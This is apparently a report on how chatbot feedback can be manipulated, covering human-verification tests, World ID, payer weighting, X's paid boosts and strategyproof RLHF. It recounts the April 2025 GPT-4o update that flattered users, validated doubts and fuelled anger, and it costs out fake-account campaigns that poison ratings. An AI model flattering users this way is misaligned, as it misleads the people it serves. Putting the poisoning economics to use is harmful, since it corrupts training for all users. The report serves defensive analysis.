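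| Follow or select moving targets | 95%, in 15 seconds | About 0% |

These results are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The models ran through standard interfaces without any adaptation to the tasks, and many failed because they were slow, which a faster model would fix. Ordinary speech software can read a phrase aloud within seconds, and a short program can follow a moving dot without a language model. Ide and Sharma also cite a study in which bots beat people on speed and accuracy at several kinds of visible puzzle. The assumption probably no longer holds for most of these tasks, and it may not hold for any of them.

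The measured failure rates would not stop a large attacker. The proof treats the machines' successes as negligible, but at a 12% success rate, about 1,670 accounts would yield 200 active ones in a given period with no human help. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test custom software or mixed teams of people and machines. They recommend switching to new kinds of task as AI improves, but somebody would have to keep finding tasks that people can do in seconds and machines can't. Some tasks would also exclude people with impaired sight, hearing or movement.

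### Regulators and irises

World ID has run into more trouble with regulators than any other defense covered so far.

| Place | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning | World collected more face and iris data than it needed |
| Kenya, May 2025 | The High Court ordered World to delete biometric data | World had used cryptocurrency to induce consent |
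| Philippines, September 2025 | The privacy commission ordered World to stop processing personal data | Undue influence, poor information and excessive collection |
| Thailand, November 2025 | The data protection regulator ordered World to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's data | Paying for scans broke data protection law |

Torpey also lists action by authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia, and The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) adds Brazil. According to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), Tools for Humanity said it would ask the Philippine commission to reconsider and that it does not store, sell or buy biometric data.

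Most of these decisions concern the payment at least as much as the scan. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation, in *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026), reported that most participants came for the cryptocurrency and misunderstood or did not know about the consent they had to give. The payment also creates a security problem, because someone who enrolled for the money may care little about the credential and sell it cheaply. World could stop paying people, but fewer would then enroll.

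World had described the purpose of its scan as checking that someone is human. Thailand's regulator found that nobody could scan twice and concluded that the system also identified individuals, which people had not agreed to, Brickinfo TV reported. World could address part of this by explaining the check for repeat scans more clearly. It couldn't drop that check, because any system that limits people to one credential must recognize someone who comes back for a second.

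If World erases the pieces of 1.2 million iris codes to comply with deletion orders, it can no longer tell that those people have enrolled before. Each of them could then get a second credential unless World also cancels the first.

The Philippine commission's other concern was that a stolen iris, unlike a password, can't be replaced, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*. World replies that there is no central collection of irises to steal. That is a real improvement on an ordinary database, but it depends on the organizations that hold the pieces of iris data never combining them, and on every Orb deleting its photographs.

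### Who gets left out, and who decides

Honest users may live far from the nearest Orb. World opened its app to more than 150 countries in October 2026, but full verification still requires an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Government credentials would help some of these users but not others. According to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, only two-thirds of countries have a basic national ID system that supports digital checks for in-person services.

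An issuer also gains power over everyone who depends on its credential. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects to a for-profit company holding that position. If Anthropic or Google counted only ratings from people with a World ID, for example, a company co-founded by the head of a competitor would decide who could influence their models. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, which would be hard to detect for a service that sees only anonymous proofs. World points to its open-source code, which lets outsiders inspect the software but doesn't prove that every Orb runs it. Having several issuers would reduce each one's power but let some people hold more than one credential.

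World ID offers less anonymity than an email address because it prevents people from keeping unconnected accounts at one service, such as one for work and one for questions about an illness. It still reveals far less than uploading a passport. Adler and colleagues fear that without systems like this, institutions overwhelmed by AI-run accounts will demand people's legal identities. Neither World ID nor a passport seems necessary yet for a thumbs up, since a company can give unverified ratings less weight.

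## Paid and verified accounts: whose feedback shapes ChatGPT

In April 2025, ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering, with no attacker or fake accounts involved. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

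OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company scores a model's answers with several reward signals during training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share v of the total reward, training favors flattery when

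0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.9 × v > 0.7 × (1 − v) + 0.4 × v

which is true once v exceeds 29%. Raising v from 25% to 30% would reverse what the model learns, even though no user had changed a single rating.

OpenAI did not measure how much of the damage the thumbs signal caused. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked good when tested separately. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more bluntly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The case is good evidence that ordinary ratings can help change a chatbot that 500 million people used each week, but it doesn't show how many ratings that took.

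Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of those tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI judged the user trial partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, and a trial judged that way can hardly catch a fault that users enjoy. It would probably also miss a campaign to promote a brand of kettle, because few people in a small trial would ask about kettles.

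Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to emphasize long-term satisfaction more when using feedback. Neither statement announced any change in whose feedback counts.

### Whose feedback companies use by default

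OpenAI, Anthropic and Google distinguish between personal and business accounts in their policies, but not between free and paid personal chatbot accounts.

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, free or paid | May train on chats unless the user opts out | May train on chats if the user allows it | May train on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on |
| Personal, with training turned off | May still train on a conversation the user rates | May still train on a conversation the user rates | May still use feedback and up to 24 hours of chats sent with it |
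| Business | No training by default | No training by default, except on conversations that someone rates | No training on chats without permission, and none on ratings for the models behind these services |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the rules for personal accounts. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), Anthropic's users had to accept or refuse training on their chats by September 28, 2025, to keep using Claude.

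Anthropic makes it easier than OpenAI or Google does for business customers' conversations to enter training. An employee can make a company's conversation available for training by clicking thumbs up, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the feedback buttons off. OpenAI lets organizations opt in to sharing feedback. Google uses ratings from its Workspace customers to fix bugs and track satisfaction.

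The difference between free and paid accounts can be sharper for developers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed the company to use prompts from developers who used its models for free to improve its products, but not prompts from paying developers. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, free users got the same protection as paying ones.

By default, feedback from the highest-paying organizations often gets a weight of zero rather than extra weight. These organizations have good reason to want this, since their conversations may contain trade secrets. But business accounts would also be among the most expensive for an attacker to imitate, so AI companies are leaving out some of their most trustworthy feedback.

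None of the three companies has said that it weights personal users' feedback by subscription tier. Google lists subscription information among the data it uses to improve its services, including its machine learning, so it presumably could weight feedback this way, but the listing is not evidence that it does.

### What paying buys on X

X is the best-documented precedent for giving paid accounts more influence, though the extra weight applies to their posts rather than their ratings. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how X's published code ranks posts. In 2023, the code multiplied the score of a paying author's post by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else.

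X has since removed those multipliers or left them in code that no longer runs. Its 2025 ranking model still receives an author's paid status as an input, but X hasn't published the model, so outsiders can't tell whether paying raises a post's score or by how much. Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing this directly by scoring matched posts with the paid status switched on and off, though X would have to allow the test.

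X also advertised this advantage when it introduced its most expensive tier in 2023, promising subscribers the "largest boost for your replies" (Fortune, 2023).

Early evidence suggests that paying for verification on Twitter made little difference to an account's engagement or visibility. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found no obvious jump in engagement right after accounts bought the blue checkmark, but it had no comparison group for this finding. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used a better method, comparing the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans, collected at the same moments in February 2023. Paid accounts gained no more visibility from the ranking than unverified ones. X published the code with the multipliers a month later, so it may have strengthened them in between, or other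 parts of the ranking may have outweighed them.

Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025) analyzed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts and found that the median reach of paying accounts was about ten times that of free ones.

| Account | Price per month | Typical views per post |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Under 100 |
| Basic | $3 | Slightly more than free |
| Premium | $8 | About 600 |
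| Premium+ | $40 | Over 1,550 |

This is only a correlation. People who pay for reach probably also have more followers and put more work into their posts. Buffer argues that follower count alone doesn't explain the gap, but it doesn't compare paying and free accounts of the same size. It also sells tools to people who want a larger audience. The true effect of paying could be anywhere from small to very large.

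Payment is also poor evidence of identity. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful check of who they were. X requires every subscriber to confirm a phone number, but an attacker can buy a verification code for about 8 cents.

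### Ten votes for $20

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users pay $20 a month, and the company counts their feedback ten times. The payers' share of the total weight is

(10 × 5%) ÷ (10 × 5% + 95%) = 34%

A subscription costs about 77 times as much as a 26-cent US phone code but carries only ten times the weight of a free account. An attacker has no reason to subscribe, because each unit of weight costs $2 through a subscription and 26 cents through a free account.

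In the kettle example, 100 of the 2,000 honest users would be paying customers. Suppose they split like everyone else, with 25 thumbs up and 75 thumbs down, and the company counts one rating per account. The table includes only the price of phone codes or subscriptions.

| Weight of a paying user | Payers' share of honest weight | Attack with free accounts | Attack with subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
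| 1 | 5% | $260 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 10% | $273 | $10,500 |
| 10 | 34% | $377 | $2,900 |
| 77 | 80% | $1,248 | $1,260 |
| Only payers count | 100% | Impossible | $1,000 |

The attacker will use whichever method is cheaper, so a weight of ten raises the cost of the attack from $260 to only $377. It rises at all only because the honest payers' votes are harder to cancel. The attack is most expensive at a weight of about 77, when 5% of users hold 80% of the influence. Ignoring free users altogether makes it cheaper again, because the company also discards 1,900 honest ratings that the attacker would otherwise have to overcome.

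Payer weighting looks somewhat better if free accounts cost more. In the earlier budget, opening an account and using it normally for a month cost $1.81. A subscription would raise that to $21.81, about 12 times as much. If payers had a weight of 12, attacking with free accounts would cost about as much as attacking with paid ones, and the attack would cost about $2,800 instead of $1,810. Payers would hold 39% of the weight.

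### Cheaper ways to look like a customer

These figures assume that the attacker pays full price. An attacker using stolen card details pays only for the details, and the cardholder may not dispute the charge until after the ratings have been used in a training run. A company could wait to give a new subscriber's ratings extra weight until the payment is unlikely to be reversed. With a five-hour training loop like Cursor's, many updates would pass before those ratings received the extra weight.

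Free trials are easier to deal with. If a trial account gets full subscriber weight, an attacker can get that weight for free, so the company should withhold it until the first real payment. It could also limit the number of accounts per card. Discounts create a similar problem, because an attacker will subscribe wherever the price is lowest.

Sharing is harder to prevent. Four friends who share one subscription count as one person under a per-user cap. A subscriber who never rates anything could rent out their unused ratings, probably for much less than $20, because the subscription is already worth its price to them. Resellers could do the same on a larger scale. The reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts had customers whose payments could cover any subscriptions it needed.

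A company could weight feedback by how many months a user has paid for instead of whether they are paying now. If full weight took six months to earn, each fully weighted fake account would cost $120, and a stolen card would have to keep working that long. But feedback from a person who subscribes for one month to finish a thesis would hardly count, and attackers would have more reason to rent accounts from long-standing subscribers.

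### Who pays, and who would lose influence

The company has reason to want paying users' opinions in particular, because they chose to spend money on the product, many of them presumably use it a lot, and the company loses revenue if they leave. Payment records also help detect fake accounts, as they did when Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek.

A subscription is weak evidence that someone's ratings are sound, and even weaker evidence that they represent other people's. A kettle manufacturer can pay the $20 from its marketing budget, while a student in Nairobi may not be able to afford it. In Buffer's sample of X accounts, 27% subscribed, and many of their owners presumably had something to promote.

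It is hard to say how far giving paying users' ratings more weight would tilt a chatbot toward particular countries, incomes, ages or uses, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose in their data policies who clicks the rating buttons or whether subscribers click them more often than free users. If subscribers rated twice as often as free users, each would have twice the influence on average even before the company applied any weight.

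Giving paying users more weight would shift a lot of influence to countries where a larger share of users pay. Suppose two countries have 1,000 raters each, and 10% of them pay in the richer country but only 1% in the poorer one. If a paying rater counts ten times as much as a non-paying one, the richer country has a total weight of 1,900 and the poorer one 1,090. The richer country's share of the influence rises from 50% to 64%.

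Weighting ratings by payment therefore seems like a bad trade. A weight of 2 does little harm to free users, but it adds only $13 to the cost of the attack on the kettle ratings. A weight high enough to raise that cost substantially would give a small group of customers a large share of the influence over the model's training. Companies would do better to use payment records to find groups of fake accounts, and to count free and paid ratings equally when nothing else looks suspicious.

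### Extra weight for people who rarely rate

A company that worries about representation might do the opposite and give more weight to people it hears from too seldom. The usual correction is

weight = share the group should have ÷ share of ratings it supplies

If Swahili speakers supply 0.5% of the ratings and the company thinks they should have 5%, each of their ratings counts ten times.

This makes the group cheap for attackers to imitate, since a language model can write the prompts in Swahili. A fake account with a 26-cent phone code then carries ten units of weight, at 2.6 cents per unit. The manufacturer could cancel the honest total of −1,000 with 100 such accounts, for $26 instead of $260. Hoang and colleagues gave the same warning about Tournesol.

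Some groups are more exposed than others, because attackers want the lowest price per unit of weight. If the company grouped users by the country of their phone number and gave Japanese users a weight of ten, each unit of weight would cost an attacker 49 cents, more than an ordinary US account. Countries where phone numbers are cheap would be easier targets.

The company could instead fix the group's total weight at 5%, however many accounts claim to belong to it. Fake Swahili speakers could then never control more than 5% of the weight, which protects everyone else, but they could still take influence from real Swahili speakers. If there are 100 real speakers, 100 fake accounts can take half of their influence, and the model's answers in Swahili may depend mostly on that small group's ratings.

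Fraud control usually makes this worse. A rare group has few established accounts, and a detector trained mostly on other people's behavior classifies the group's behavior as unusual. Requiring proof of personhood before giving its members extra weight would exclude most of them if few can enroll. The company's safest option is probably to recruit and pay a panel of people from the group, whom it can check individually. This is slow and expensive, but 100 raters would be enough to replace the ones in this example.

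### Customers who exaggerate

A real customer with one account can also manipulate training by reporting stronger preferences than they have. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what must be given up to remove this incentive. In the paper, a training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report.

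Methods that maximize total satisfaction fail this test. Suppose one user cares only about brevity and another only about warmth, and the company can choose between two styles of answer. Style A scores 0.5 on each quality, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Total satisfaction is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the company chooses A if both users vote honestly.

The first user can change this by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Their reported satisfaction with A then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This lowers A's total to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75. The first user's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second user's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one person who misreports can make such a method's outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

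Completely removing the incentive to misreport preferences can greatly reduce people's total satisfaction. With k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, when there are at least three options, a voting rule that nobody can game must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

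A rule that follows one voter can be terrible for everyone else. Suppose that voter likes two answers almost equally but slightly prefers the first, while everyone else loves the second and gets nothing from the first. The rule picks the first answer, which satisfies one person out of k, when the second would have satisfied practically all of them. With 2,000 people, the first answer provides about 0.05% of the total satisfaction that was possible.

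Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates how much each person values each quality of an answer, then takes the median for each quality. If five people value warmth at −1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.04 and the median is 0.2. If the first person exaggerates to −10, the average drops to −1.76, but the median stays at 0.2. The estimates are uncertain, so the method chooses the model that performs best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data.

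The most that a person can gain by misreporting is then roughly proportional to

√(d ÷ n)

where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons cut the possible gain in half. The bound also depends on how well those comparisons cover the different ways the model could behave.

The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. One part of the bound on lost satisfaction grows in proportion to k × √(d ÷ n), so if the number of people doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast only 3.5 votes each on average. The method also assumes that a model can adjust every quality independently, which is unrealistic for pairs such as brevity and thoroughness. The results are mathematical proofs, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work with real customers.

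If the company gave each paying user more than 19 times the weight of a free user, the 5% of users who pay would hold over half the weight, and whenever they agreed they could set the median by themselves. Fake accounts are a problem even with equal weights, because the guarantee covers only one person submitting one set of ratings. In the kettle example, 500 honest users like the recommendation and 1,500 don't. The manufacturer needs 1,000 fake accounts to pull the median to the midpoint, the same number it needs when the company adds up the thumbs.
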